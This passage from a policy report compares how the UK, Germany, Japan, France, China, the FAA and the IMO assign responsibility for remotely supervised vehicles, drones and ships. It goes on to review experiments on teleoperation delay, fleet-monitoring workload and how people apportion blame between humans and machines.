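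The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until a statement of safety principles takes effect. In October 2026, the trade association techUK reported that Parliament still had to approve the statement, and it expected a further consultation on the wider rules around the turn of the year (*Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*). Broader deployment is expected from 2027, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

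### What a British operator will have to prove

The details of operator licensing are still undecided. The Department for Transport collected evidence on them from December 2025 to March 2026 through *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). By late July it had not published a response, according to Simmons & Simmons.

An operator will need a good reputation and sound finances. The Department suggests judging reputation by past convictions and by whether the company has misled regulators anywhere in the world, and finances by bankruptcies, debts and audited accounts. Like any minimum asset rule, the financial test could exclude small firms that would operate safely, and the Department says it does not want to discourage new entrants.

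The Department largely accepts the industry position on remote assistance. It states that an assistant's tasks "should not be safety critical" and that the software should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Yet it also asks what training, health checks, vetting and working hours assistants should have, and what should determine how many vehicles one assistant may support, though it does not suggest a number.

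Remote driving could have a limited place under an operator's licence. The Department describes three uses:

- A remote driver could move a faulty van to the side of the road at low speed.
- She could take over briefly when advice is not enough to get a vehicle past an obstacle.
- She could routinely drive a truck between the motorway and a logistics hub while the software drives the motorway section.

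The third use needs the most staff, because it occurs on every trip. The Department expects every remote driver to hold a licence for the type of vehicle she drives.

An operator that contracts out its control room will keep ultimate legal and regulatory responsibility for overseeing the journeys, so it could not argue that the contractor should answer to the regulator instead. The Department still wants views on what restrictions to place on such contracts.

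Heavy truck operators already need a goods vehicle licence, so the same company could need two licences with overlapping rules on maintenance and finances. Many van fleets have never needed a goods licence. Weightmans expects driverless vans to subject these businesses to formal record-keeping and oversight for the first time, which adds to the cost of supervision even before they hire anyone.

### The Law Commission's plan for remote driving

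Current British law does not expressly require a driver to be inside the vehicle. The Law Commission found that the resulting uncertainty may deter careful companies while less careful ones exploit it. The law also puts most of the responsibility on the individual remote driver, even when the organisation is at fault.

The Commission therefore advised that a licensed organisation should oversee every vehicle driven remotely from beyond the driver's line of sight. If the organisation's fleet includes authorised self-driving vehicles, its no-user-in-charge operator's licence would cover both remote driving and remote assistance. The Commission wanted one licence partly because the two are often hard to tell apart. A company that only drives conventional vehicles remotely would need a separate licence. Remote driving without either licence would be an offence, which would close the possible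 gap in the 2024 Act.

To get a licence, a company would have to submit a safety case covering the data link, what the vehicle does if the link fails, the design of the workstation, and staff training and rest. The company should also have to explain who checks the tyres and what happens after a crash. Withholding safety information would be a crime.

The individual driver would remain criminally liable, but would have a new defence if a competent and careful driver in her position would not have known of the danger or could not have avoided the offence. If her screen froze just before the van reached a cyclist, a court would judge her by what she could see and do, and the regulator could penalise the company for the equipment. The defence would not help her if she was looking at her phone while the screen was working.

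The Commission also wanted to make it a crime to drive a vehicle in Britain from abroad, unless an international agreement made enforcement possible. A driver in another country is difficult to prosecute, and inspectors cannot easily check whether she gets her breaks. Police would be able to stop and seize the vehicle even when the driver was out of reach. Starship, which makes sidewalk robots, suggested licensing and a physical presence in Britain instead. The ban would apply to driving, so a company could still argue that its overseas staff only give advice.

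### Why a British victim would claim from an insurer

Britain decides who supervises a vehicle separately from who first pays an injured person. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which applies to vehicles the government has listed as automated, the insurer must compensate people for harm that an insured vehicle causes while driving itself. The injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.

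The insurer can reduce the cyclist's compensation if he was partly to blame. After paying him, it can claim against whoever caused the crash, such as a developer whose software failed to brake. The policy does not have to cover damage to the van itself or to goods it carries for payment, so a customer with broken eggs would have to rely on her contract with the shop.

This arrangement also avoids much of the dispute about remote assistants. If an assistant approves a bad path and the software follows it, the van is arguably still driving itself, and the insurer pays whether or not the assistant was careless. If a remote driver takes the controls, the 2018 Act no longer clearly applies. The Law Commission therefore advised extending the same protection to remote driving, and wanted it to cover even crashes caused by someone who had hijacked the vehicle. In its call for evidence, the Department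 accepted that policies may also need to cover remote human intervention.

As in the earlier example, insurance gives the fleet operator a reason to hire another supervisor only if doing so lowers the premium.

### Germany, Japan, France and China

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, makes a driverless vehicle's keeper responsible for ensuring that someone carries out "technical supervision". The keeper is the person or company that uses the vehicle on its own account, which for a delivery van will usually be the fleet operator. The technical supervisor must be a human who can switch off the automated system and approve manoeuvres.

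Under the German rules, if the van cannot get past the fallen branch, it moves into a minimal risk condition, proposes a way to continue and sends her the information she needs to judge it. She may approve the manoeuvre only if that information is good enough and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The van must also check the manoeuvre and refuse it if it would put people at risk. German law therefore gives the assistant a safety duty without making her the only safeguard. This is closer to Koopman's view of the assistant as a decider than to the industry's view of her as an adviser with no safety role.

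The supervisor needs better qualifications than most call-centre workers have. A 2022 ordinance required training in engineering or a related technical field, instruction on the vehicle and a driving licence. The law sets no fixed number of vehicles per supervisor, so a company can spread the higher salary over several vans. The vehicle's keeper is liable to injured people without proof of fault, and the keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor.

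Japan has separate rules for sidewalk robots and larger vehicles. Since April 2023, a business has been able to run a remotely operated delivery robot on sidewalks after notifying the local public safety commission. The robot may be up to 1.2 metres long and 0.7 metres wide, must travel no faster than 6 kilometres an hour, and must give way to pedestrians. It must also have an emergency stop button, which a passer-by can press but has no legal duty to.

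A Japanese company that operates Level 4 motor vehicles needs a permit and must appoint a supervisor, who may work remotely. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the fire service if someone is hurt and send a colleague to the scene, so the company also needs staff who can reach the vehicle. The party that puts a motor vehicle into operation for its own benefit is mainly liable for injuries the vehicle causes, and compulsory insurance backs this liability. For a delivery van, that party would normally be the fleet operator.

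France puts more emphasis on the manufacturer. Under a 2021 ordinance, the manufacturer can be criminally responsible for injuries that occur while an automated system controls the vehicle, if the system was at fault. The accompanying rules for automated transport services, including those for remote staff, were written for services that carry passengers. Delivery trials could instead use a 2019 law, which makes the company with the trial permit pay traffic fines incurred while the automated system drives. Civil liability falls on the vehicle's driver or keeper and its insurer, so the party that compensates an injured cyclist may not be the one a prosecutor would charge.

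Chinese rules differ by city and by type of vehicle. Shenzhen's regulations, in force since August 2022, hold the owner or manager responsible when a fully automated vehicle with no driver breaks a traffic rule. The owner or manager also compensates the victim if the vehicle is at fault, and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. This is close to the arrangement that favours an injured cyclist who cannot tell which company made the mistake.

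China's transport ministry has been stricter about staffing. Under its trial guidelines of December 2023, one remote safety officer could supervise up to three fully automated taxis in approved areas, but automated goods vehicles were in principle to have a safety officer on board. Having an officer on board would remove most of the labour saving from an automated truck. Small unmanned delivery vans have often run under local pilot schemes instead, such as Beijing's 2021 scheme, which treated them as non-motor vehicles.

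### Different answers for the same robot

In 2019, Texas named the business as the operator of a sidewalk robot, and Washington named a human agent. The laws don't show whether either choice makes a robot less likely to hit someone or block a wheelchair ramp. The agent in Washington may be watching another robot, and the business in Texas may treat traffic tickets as a small cost of each delivery. To find out which rule works better, researchers would have to compare similar robots on similar streets under each rule, taking into account how often police enforced it and whether injured people collected any compensation.

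## How drone and ship rules choose the person in charge

States that wrote sidewalk robot laws could decide from scratch who counts as the operator, because nobody had been in charge of such a robot before. In aviation and shipping, the law traditionally makes a named individual responsible for the safety of each craft, whether the pilot in command of an aircraft or the master of a ship. Now that drones and a few cargo ships travel with nobody aboard, the two sectors are taking different approaches. US regulators propose to replace the drone pilot with a responsible company. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has kept the master but lets that person work ashore.

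### The pilot who keeps the drone in sight

Part 107, the ordinary US rule for small commercial drones, requires each flight to have a remote pilot in command. RotaryXC's training guide *Remote PIC Responsibilities* describes the job. The pilot takes on the role before take-off and is directly responsible for the safety and legality of the flight. She must make sure that the drone would not endanger anyone if she lost control of it. Someone without a certificate may fly the drone only if the pilot in command supervises directly and can take over at once. She can hand the role to another certificated pilot mid-flight, as long as the drone stays in sight.

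The drone pilot's position is close to that of Monday's driver in the van. She has one craft and can see what is around it, and an official who wants to know who was in charge can find her. But her pilot certificate depends on a knowledge test about regulations and basic aviation, with no test of flying skill.

A drone that has to stay in sight can deliver only over short distances. Companies that fly further currently need waivers, exemptions or the kind of approval that small airlines hold.

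### A company in place of the pilot

In August 2025, the US agencies for aviation and transport security proposed Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight (FAA and TSA, 2025). It would cover package delivery and end paid deliveries under Part 107. It would not allow drones to carry people (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, 2025).

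DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasons for dropping the pilot. The agency first argues that drone companies rely on technology partly because a drone does not carry "a responsible person" who could keep the flight safe from inside. As software takes over the flying, a pilot has less to do, so the FAA sees no need to certify one. It would instead "shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations".

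That explains why a pilot's certificate is a weak safeguard for a drone that flies itself. Putting a company in charge may not be a strong safeguard either, because that depends on whether the company can pay for the harm it causes and whether the FAA checks on it.

The company would appoint an operations supervisor, who would have "final authority" over the safe and secure operation of all its drones but would not fly them. The company, rather than the FAA, would decide whether she was qualified by training, experience or expertise. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, her job is to make sure that flights follow the rules and that staff know their work.

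Flight coordinators work under her, overseeing drones in the air and intervening if necessary. A coordinator needs five hours' experience with the drone model within the past 12 months, but no pilot certificate. The proposal also rules out joysticks and other manual flight controls. A coordinator could press a button to change a drone's speed, height or heading, and the software would carry out the order. In Shi and colleagues' terms for road vehicles, a coordinator is probably closer to an assistant than to a remote driver.

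Responsibility would still be traceable to individuals, because the company would have to record the names of the staff assigned to each flight, along with the route and the landing place. After an accident, investigators could find the coordinator as quickly as they could find a remote assistant in a click log, so they could still blame her for a workload that the supervisor chose. The supervisor's title at least gives them a reason to examine that choice. But the supervisor may be an employee on a fixed budget, in which case whoever refused her request for more staff made the decision that mattered.

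The proposal closely ties the supervisor role to the existence of a business. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* describes an exception for hobbyists, who could fly one drone up to 10 nautical miles away without an operations supervisor or a company manual. With no company to hold responsible, the proposal relies on one person flying one drone.

### How many drones one person may handle

A company with a delivery permit could have up to 100 drones, each weighing no more than 55 pounds. It would need a certificate for heavier drones, larger fleets or busier areas, and would then face closer FAA review and have to run a formal safety management system. These fleet limits don't specify how many people must watch the drones.

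The manufacturer's operating instructions would state how many drones each coordinator may have. The company also could not give a coordinator more drones than she can manage safely "under normal and emergency conditions", as *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) summarises the duty. The FAA would judge case by case any plan to fly several drones at once.

The duty could be expensive if "emergency" is read literally. Suppose 100 drones needed as much help as the 100 sidewalk robots in the staffing example. If a citywide problem meant that each person could handle only three drones, the fleet would need 34 people instead of the usual seven or so. The company would have to employ all 34 every day, or show that its drones can land safely without help when too many of them need it. Most companies would presumably rely on automatic landing, which would make it more important than the coordinator.

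Giving the manufacturer a say is useful because it knows how often its software needs help. But it can also sell more drones if it promises low labour costs in its manual. The fleet operator's separate duty is a useful check on this, since only the operator knows how many long shifts a coordinator has already worked that week. The proposal would allow 14-hour shifts and 50-hour weeks.

The draft rule is less clear about whether every flight needs a coordinator. DroneXL interprets it as requiring a company to have one only if the manufacturer's instructions do, so a drone could fly with nobody monitoring it if the FAA accepted instructions that didn't require a coordinator. The FAA's fact sheet, however, lists the coordinator as a required position for companies with a certificate. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that some experts find the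 draft inconsistent about when one supervisor may oversee a whole fleet.

### The case for keeping a pilot

Many drone companies object to removing the pilot role, even though doing so could save them money. DroneUp, a drone delivery company, argues that the change undermines the certification standards that US aviation safety depends on, and calls "flight coordinator" an ambiguous term. Other commenters warned that high-level commands would remove human intervention as a last line of defence and ground businesses that rely on skilled pilots (summarised in DLA Piper, 2025).

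The second objection is partly right. Someone who can only press a button for a new heading cannot steer a damaged drone around a playground, but she can still send a working drone away from one, so the proposal would limit human intervention rather than end it. The appeal to certification is weaker for pilots who hold only a Part 107 certificate, which does not require a flying test.

A remote pilot also has little time to act when a drone loses lift. The proposal would keep drones below 400 feet, and a drone that loses all lift at that height reaches the ground in about five seconds, or a little more with air resistance. A pilot supervising several drones might not have found the right screen by then. A parachute or a spare motor would help more, and the manufacturer decides whether to include them.

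The proposal would also make some pilots of other aircraft responsible for avoiding drones. At present, drones give way to all other aircraft. Under Part 108, a helicopter or light aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to a delivery drone, except near airports, in busy airspace and over the most crowded places. If a helicopter flies at 120 miles an hour and a drone comes towards it at 60, they cover the last mile between them in 20 seconds, and in that time the pilot has to spot something the size of a coffee table. More than half of the first-round comments concerned this change, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

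The helicopter pilot never agreed to supervise drone deliveries, just as the passer-by who finds a driverless van blocking a driveway never agreed to supervise the van. Expecting the pilot to watch for drones is less odd, because she is trained and has a duty to look out for other aircraft, but the drone company still benefits from her attention without paying for it.

AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final rule has been under White House review since July 10, 2026. The FAA's legal deadline is December 7, and as of December 3 it had not published the rule. When the agency reopened comments in January, it asked only about right of way and the devices that make aircraft visible to one another. Any change to the supervisor's or coordinator's role in the final rule will therefore probably come from objections companies made in 2025.

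### A master who can work ashore

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted its code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The voluntary code applies to cargo ships and took effect on July 1. IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030, to come into force in January 2032 (IMO, 2026). In the meantime, governments can try the code out and report what goes wrong.

The MASS Code covers ships with and without a crew. *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) describes four degrees of autonomy. At the first, the crew stays aboard and software helps with decisions. At the second, people ashore operate the ship, with seafarers available on board. At the third, people ashore operate it with no crew aboard. At the fourth, the ship's own systems decide what to do.

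At every degree of autonomy, the ship has a master, who keeps overall responsibility at all times, even from ashore. Morgan stresses that the master must actually be able to intervene, not just be named on a document. The country where the ship is registered must also certify the control room, which the code calls a remote operations centre. This involves inspecting the organisation's equipment and procedures, but the inspection does not replace the master's responsibility.

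This condition is stricter than the one the FAA would set for an operations supervisor, who can be the final authority over 100 drones without having any controls in front of her. It also gives the master some protection. If the satellite link is so poor that she cannot change the ship's course, the code's condition is not met, and it would be hard to treat the collision as simply her mistake. The case is harder if the link works for most of the voyage but fails when she needs to change course. She would still be responsible but without the means to exercise that responsibility, much like the operators at Three Mile Island, who had a misleading indicator light.

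Some of a master's traditional work also depends on having people aboard. The barge *Anna C* sank because nobody was aboard to notice the leak. A master ashore could have saved the barge only if it had carried a water sensor and someone had answered the master's call for a pump. The owner of a crewless ship has to decide before departure which of these jobs sensors will do, which will wait until port and which will need a crew sent out by boat.

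### What the ship code leaves unsettled

For a shipowner, the number of ships per master may matter more than where the master sits. IMO's announcement and Morgan's account give no limit, but the condition that she must be able to intervene implies one. Traffic makes that limit lower than her average workload would suggest. Suppose each close encounter with another vessel takes 15 minutes of her attention. She could probably look after several ships in mid-ocean, but if two of them reached a busy strait five minutes apart, she would have to neglect one or divide her attention. A master with a dozen ships would have a job much like that of a drone company's operations supervisor.

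Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, finds a tension in the code, which defines autonomous systems as ones that work without human assistance yet requires human oversight. It is unclear whether a remote operations centre must be staffed or could be automatic. If it must be staffed, Friedman doubts that any ship function could be completely autonomous as the code defines it. But IMO's promise to keep humans at the core of shipping means little if the centre can run without them.

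Friedman worked from an advance draft because the final text, an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (July 2026), was not yet public. The draft also called for a safe minimum number of people on board. A crewless ship would presumably need its flag state, the country where it is registered, to accept zero as that minimum.

The contradiction is less serious than Friedman suggests if "autonomous" describes a task and "oversight" applies to the voyage. A ship can hold its course for six hours without help while someone has the authority to overrule it. Car makers use the same distinction when a Level 4 van drives itself and a person in an office can order it to stop. The distinction is less useful for the question about the control room, because a master who only reads automatic reports may not know that there is anything to overrule.

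Two of Friedman's other concerns come from the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The first involves "innocent passage", the right of foreign ships to pass through a country's coastal waters if they do not threaten it. An autonomous ship's sensors may unintentionally gather information about the coast, and the coastal state could then treat the passage as a threat. Such a dispute is harder to settle when the master is remote, because she may be in a third country where the coast guard cannot question or arrest her. The Law Commission wanted to ban remote driving from abroad for a similar reason.

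The second concern is pollution, which the convention describes as something humans do. Friedman asks whether a spill that software caused without human intervention would count. It probably would, because people still fuelled the ship and sent it to sea, and states have a separate duty to prevent pollution from vessels. Those who have to clean up a spill could argue this more easily if the ship still had a human master with real powers.

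### Why the air and the sea chose differently

Tradition is part of the explanation. The law of the sea convention requires every ship to be in the charge of a master and qualified officers, so IMO could not drop the master without contradicting a treaty. It also needed a text that many governments would accept, and 126 delegations had valid credentials at the May session. The FAA writes rules for one country, and its remote pilot is a recent adaptation of an older idea. Even so, Part 108 is a large change for an aviation regulator. Commercial UAV News points out that earlier flight rules regulate pilots, aircraft and procedures and barely mention the technology, whereas Part 108 regulates data flows and the logic of the automation.

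Money explains more. In an invented example, a ship makes 50 voyages a year with 1,000 containers each. Keeping one qualified person on duty ashore around the clock takes about five people. At $150,000 each, they cost the owner $750,000 a year, or $15 for each container, which may hold goods worth many thousands of dollars. For a drone that made as few trips as the sidewalk robot in the staffing example, a dedicated supervisor would add $12 to the price of a meal that may itself cost less than that.

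A ship also has more people to remove. An owner who replaces a crew of 15 with one person ashore for each ship still saves most of the wages. A drone already has only one pilot, so the only way to save on pilots' pay is to give each pilot more drones.

The time available to a remote worker differs just as widely. Suppose she takes ten seconds to connect and understand the scene. At the typical speeds assumed here, each craft moves this far before she can act:

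| Craft | Assumed speed | Distance in ten seconds | How it can wait for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ship | 12 knots | 60 m | By slowing or drifting, if it is in open water |
| Delivery drone | 60 mph | 270 m | By hovering until the battery runs low, or landing |
| Sidewalk robot | 6 mph | 27 m | By stopping, unless it is crossing a road |
| Delivery van | 30 mph | 130 m | By stopping at the kerb |
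| Long-distance truck | 65 mph | 290 m | By stopping on the shoulder, if there is one |

The ship may travel less than its own length. If another ship six nautical miles away is heading straight towards it at the same speed, the master has 15 minutes to avoid a collision. She must act sooner than that, because a large ship turns slowly and may need a mile or more to stop. But she still has time to look at the radar, call the other bridge and change her mind. She has far less time in a crowded harbour, where ships have traditionally taken a local pilot aboard.

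### What a robot, a van and a truck can borrow

A sidewalk robot has most in common with the delivery drone. Both are light and carry cheap loads, and one person has to look after many of them. The FAA's arrangement would also solve a problem in the state robot laws. Under Washington's definition, ten supervisors can all be the operator of every robot at once, and Texas names a business but doesn't require it to identify anyone inside it. Under a rule like Part 108, the business would be responsible, a named manager would have authority over staffing, and a log would show which worker had which robot. The maker's manual could also set a maximum number of robots per worker, which none of the five state definitions does.

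The comparison with drones fails on the sidewalk, where a robot meets people who ordered nothing and received no instructions. Drone companies would fly in FAA-approved areas, take off from sites with controlled access and share their planned routes to avoid other drones. They would also have to tell customers how to stay clear of the aircraft, which gives customers a small safety task without putting them in charge. A sidewalk robot, however, can stop within a step or two, so it depends less on keeping people away.

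A delivery van moves too fast for a remote master to supervise it like a ship, and it drives too close to other people for the drone rules to suit it. Rules for vans could still adopt the ship code's condition that the person responsible must be able to intervene. A company then could not put a remote assistant in charge of avoiding a cyclist, because the van might travel 130 metres before she understood the scene. It could put her in charge of tasks she can affect, such as approving a path while the van is stopped or clearing a blocked lane. Responsibility for a collision would have to rest with a company. Neither the drone rules nor the ship rules do much to help an injured cyclist, because a drone company's duty to report property damage above $500 would not get him an ambulance.

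Like ships, long-distance trucks carry valuable loads on long routes, and an hour's delay rarely ruins the trip. But a truck has only one driver to remove, so giving each truck its own remote supervisor would use up most of the savings in wages. Trucks also travel at 65 miles an hour a lane's width from other vehicles, so a supervisor would have seconds to respond to trouble, compared with minutes for a ship's master.

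The harbour pilot is a better model for part of the journey. A remote driver could take over between the motorway exit and the depot, where speeds are low and one person can give the truck her full attention. On the motorway, where she could not react in time, the company would answer for the driving, and a named manager would answer for how many trucks each worker is assigned. The log would have to show exactly when the remote driver took over. Otherwise, anyone the truck hit near the exit would first have to establish who was in charge.

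## Experiments on remote supervision and on blame

The ship code requires the person in charge to be able to intervene, but this is useful only if someone at a distant screen can notice trouble and act in time. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly in simulators. In separate experiments, psychologists have described crashes to members of the public and asked them who was to blame.

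### Driving with a delayed picture

A remote driver sees the road slightly late, and her commands take a moment to reach the vehicle. *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) describes a 2019 simulator experiment that is the usual source for the claim that trouble starts at about 300 milliseconds. Twenty-eight licensed drivers used a steering wheel, pedals and three monitors to steer a simulated car between pylons, follow a winding road and park. The researchers delayed the picture and the driver's commands by the same 0, 150 or 300 milliseconds, which added a round-trip delay of 0, 300 or 600 milliseconds. The equipment added another 67 milliseconds.

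| Added delay, there and back | Speed between pylons | Speed on winding road | Speed while parking | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 km/h | 38.3 km/h | 4.3 km/h | 4.5 |
| 300 ms | 17.9 km/h | 34.6 km/h | 4.6 km/h | 7.5 |
| 600 ms | 14.9 km/h | 31.4 km/h | 4.0 km/h | 13.0 |

These figures are medians. An extra 300 milliseconds of delay slowed people significantly between the pylons but not on the winding road. At 600 milliseconds, they slowed down on both courses and left the lane more often between the pylons. Neither delay had a significant effect on parking. Neumeier concludes that a trained remote driver could manage with a round-trip delay of less than 300 milliseconds.

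*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) summarises the experiment as showing that a delay of 150 milliseconds did no significant harm and 300 did. Those are the delays in each direction, so the drivers faced round-trip delays of 300 and 600 milliseconds.

In their own simulator study, Trautmannsheimer and colleagues had 25 people drive through situations that might defeat an automated vehicle, such as a broken traffic light and a rail crossing with a faulty gate. The equipment had a delay of 413 milliseconds before the researchers added any more. Adding 300 milliseconds instead of 100 multiplied the crash rate by 2.3, but crashes were so rare that the true effect could be anything from a 31% reduction to a more than sevenfold increase. Average speed barely changed, but the drivers made more steering corrections. The researchers also report that the drivers'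 hearts beat faster, but this is doubtful because the published table also shows longer gaps between heartbeats, which would mean a slower heart rate.

Two other recent experiments also found that delay worsens remote driving. Lim (2025) found that people driving remotely in a simulated city began to follow their path less accurately and take longer when the delay reached 300 milliseconds. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steered a small mobile robot, which makes it the closest of these studies to sidewalk delivery. They drove more slowly as the delay grew, apparently to keep control, but still became less accurate.

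Slowing down is a sensible response to delay, and a fleet operator could require it by linking a vehicle's top speed to the quality of its connection. During a 300-millisecond delay, a sidewalk robot at 6 miles an hour travels about 80 centimetres, while a truck at 65 miles an hour travels almost 9 metres. The average delay is a poor guide to safety, because a remote driver who is comfortable for most of a trip may still have too little control when a cyclist appears. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite a test system with a total delay of 150 to 200 milliseconds over a mobile network, but also US measurements of up to 358 milliseconds.

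### Joining the scene cold

Even with a perfect connection, a worker who has just opened a video feed needs time to understand it. Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. The best-known figures for how long this takes come from people inside cars. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research showing that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds for responding to a request to take over.

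A remote worker may need longer than someone in the car, who has at least felt it brake and has some idea which road she is on. Giving the remote worker more cameras does not necessarily help. In *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022), volunteers watched driving videos with or without a rear view and sound, then answered questions about the scene. They did worse with the rear view. In another of Mutzenich's experiments, people watching 360-degree videos made quick choices about what they saw, and were faster and more accurate with a headset than with a screen.

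Schrank (2026) tested something closer to the remote assistant's decision about the branch. In a laboratory, 37 people answered requests from an automated vehicle at a busy city junction, using one of three camera views. The view affected how long they took to decide, and the best view depended on the situation. In fog, adding information from the vehicle's other sensors to the video partly made up for the poor visibility. An assistant's speed could therefore depend on which display her employer chose.

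### Long watches and larger fleets

A worker who watches continuously has to stay alert when nothing is happening. Researchers on partly automated cars, quoted in The Psychologist, say that even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long periods. In *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues studied fatigue and attention in people who supervise shuttles from on board. They call for better ways to keep these operators aware over time, especially as they grow more confident in the vehicle.

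Standard laboratory tests of vigilance may not predict how well someone can watch several machines. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, points out that a person with several drones has to switch between tasks while automation helps with some of them. Wohleber therefore had 131 people carry out simulated surveillance with multiple drones and varied how reliable the automation was. Switching might keep a supervisor alert, but she can miss a problem with one drone while looking at another.

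The most direct recent test of fleet size is *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), by Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University. They asked 24 people to watch video of three, five, seven or nine simulated vehicles driving around suburban Coventry. Participants had to spot vehicles that needed help and pass them to a separate remote operator. Their situation awareness was best with five vehicles, and they monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage and called for help that the vehicles did not need.

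Accounts of what happened with nine vehicles differ. The paper's abstract describes nine as manageable for short surges without a significant loss of performance, while Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance "dropped considerably". Five is therefore the safer number to plan with. In the earlier staffing example, a supervisor who watched five sidewalk robots would cost $2.40 a delivery, compared with $0.96 when eight supervisors only answered requests from 100 robots. The operator would also have to pay people to deal with the problems the supervisor found.

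Participants had to decide whether a stopped vehicle was stuck or just waiting at a red light. They took 13 seconds to respond on average, according to Coventry University. A van at 30 miles an hour would cover about 175 metres in that time, but the figure is not a braking reaction time, because it made sense for participants to watch for a while before calling for help. The experiment therefore gives a limit for finding stranded vehicles, but it does not show that one person can prevent five moving vehicles from hitting someone.

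The experiment in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) also provides little evidence about boredom. Each trial lasted 15 minutes, and each vehicle presented a situation that might need help about once every ten minutes, so a participant with five vehicles faced one roughly every two minutes. The supervisor of a reliable fleet might wait hours for one.

Participants relied heavily on the vehicle's display, sending help 92% of the time when it showed a request for help and leaving the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it did not. Much of this agreement was probably correct, since most stops needed no help, but it still suggests that a supervisor may not be a very independent check on a vehicle that fails to detect a problem. Bogg and Birrell also found that people were more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still, especially when it was dropping off or picking up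 passengers. A van that waits while a customer unloads groceries might prompt the same needless interventions.

Better equipment might raise the limit. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, compared visual warnings with touch signals for ground vehicles and aircraft. Touch signals, with or without visual ones, improved awareness without adding to workload. However, participants rated their own awareness, and someone can feel well informed while missing a hazard.

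Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports a much higher number. In research involving Oregon State University, one person supervised more than 100 ground and aerial robots without an excessive workload. This finding may be useful for someone who directs a swarm as a group, but a tolerable workload does not show that the supervisor would notice one delivery robot rolling towards a child.

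### What a remote worker can be held to

These results support different standards for watching a vehicle continuously and for answering a stopped vehicle's request. A remote driver who controls one vehicle at low speed with a short delay can plausibly be responsible for avoiding a hazard that her screen showed clearly and in time. The vehicle might be a truck crossing a depot yard or a robot on a quiet path. As speed or delay increases, she has less control, and judging her like a driver in the cab becomes harder to justify.

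No experiment described here shows that one person can watch several moving vehicles and reliably stop each one before a collision. Fleet operators can ask a remote supervisor to find stuck vehicles, but they should not count on her to prevent collisions. If she also has to deal with the problems she finds, a supervisor with five vans leaves four unwatched whenever she helps one, unless a colleague can take over. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, cite the argument that nobody can help one vehicle and oversee a whole fleet at the same time. They give the two jobs to a remote operator and a fleet manager, although they accept that one person might do both in a small fleet.

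Answering a request from a stopped van is much more manageable. As Bogdoll and colleagues explain, the standard definition of remote assistance sets no real-time requirement. If the cyclist is in plain view and the assistant has time to look, she can reasonably be expected not to approve a path through him. She cannot be held responsible for a cyclist who comes into view after she clicks, so the software still has to brake for him. If people in a car can need up to 20 seconds to understand the road, an employer that gives an assistant four seconds makes careful work unlikely.

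The exact thresholds are less certain than this distinction. Most participants were young, and few had done the job before. The average age was 27.5 in Trautmannsheimer and colleagues' study, which recruited mainly at a university. Trained workers might do better, but they also face night shifts, real mobile networks and months of routine, which a short simulator session leaves out. Volunteers may also take more risks in a simulator because crashes there don't hurt anyone. Some researchers have begun to use real vehicles. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), 18 people remotely drove full-size vehicles around a test circuit and had to stop precisely at a marked line. This avoids the problem of artificial driving physics, but the participants were under 24 on average, and most had little or no experience of remote driving.

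### Whom people blame when a human and a machine both fail

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and their co-authors (2020) gave people short descriptions of a car killing a pedestrian. In most versions, one driver, human or machine, controlled the car while a second driver monitored the first and could override it. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, on scales up to 100.

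In some stories the first driver was on a safe course and the second wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. People blamed whoever had made the mistake. In the first study, with 786 participants, making the mistake raised a driver's rating by about 64 points, and whether that driver was human or a machine made no reliable difference.

In other stories the first driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, so both had erred. People then rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine in each of the first two studies. The machine's own rating depended on whether it shared the car with a human:

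| Who drove, and who was meant to step in | Rating of the car or its maker, study 1 | Rating of the car or its maker, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | – | 75.6 |
| Machine drove, machine monitored | 68.0 | – |
| Machine drove, human monitored | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| Human drove, machine monitored | 53.4 | 48.5 |

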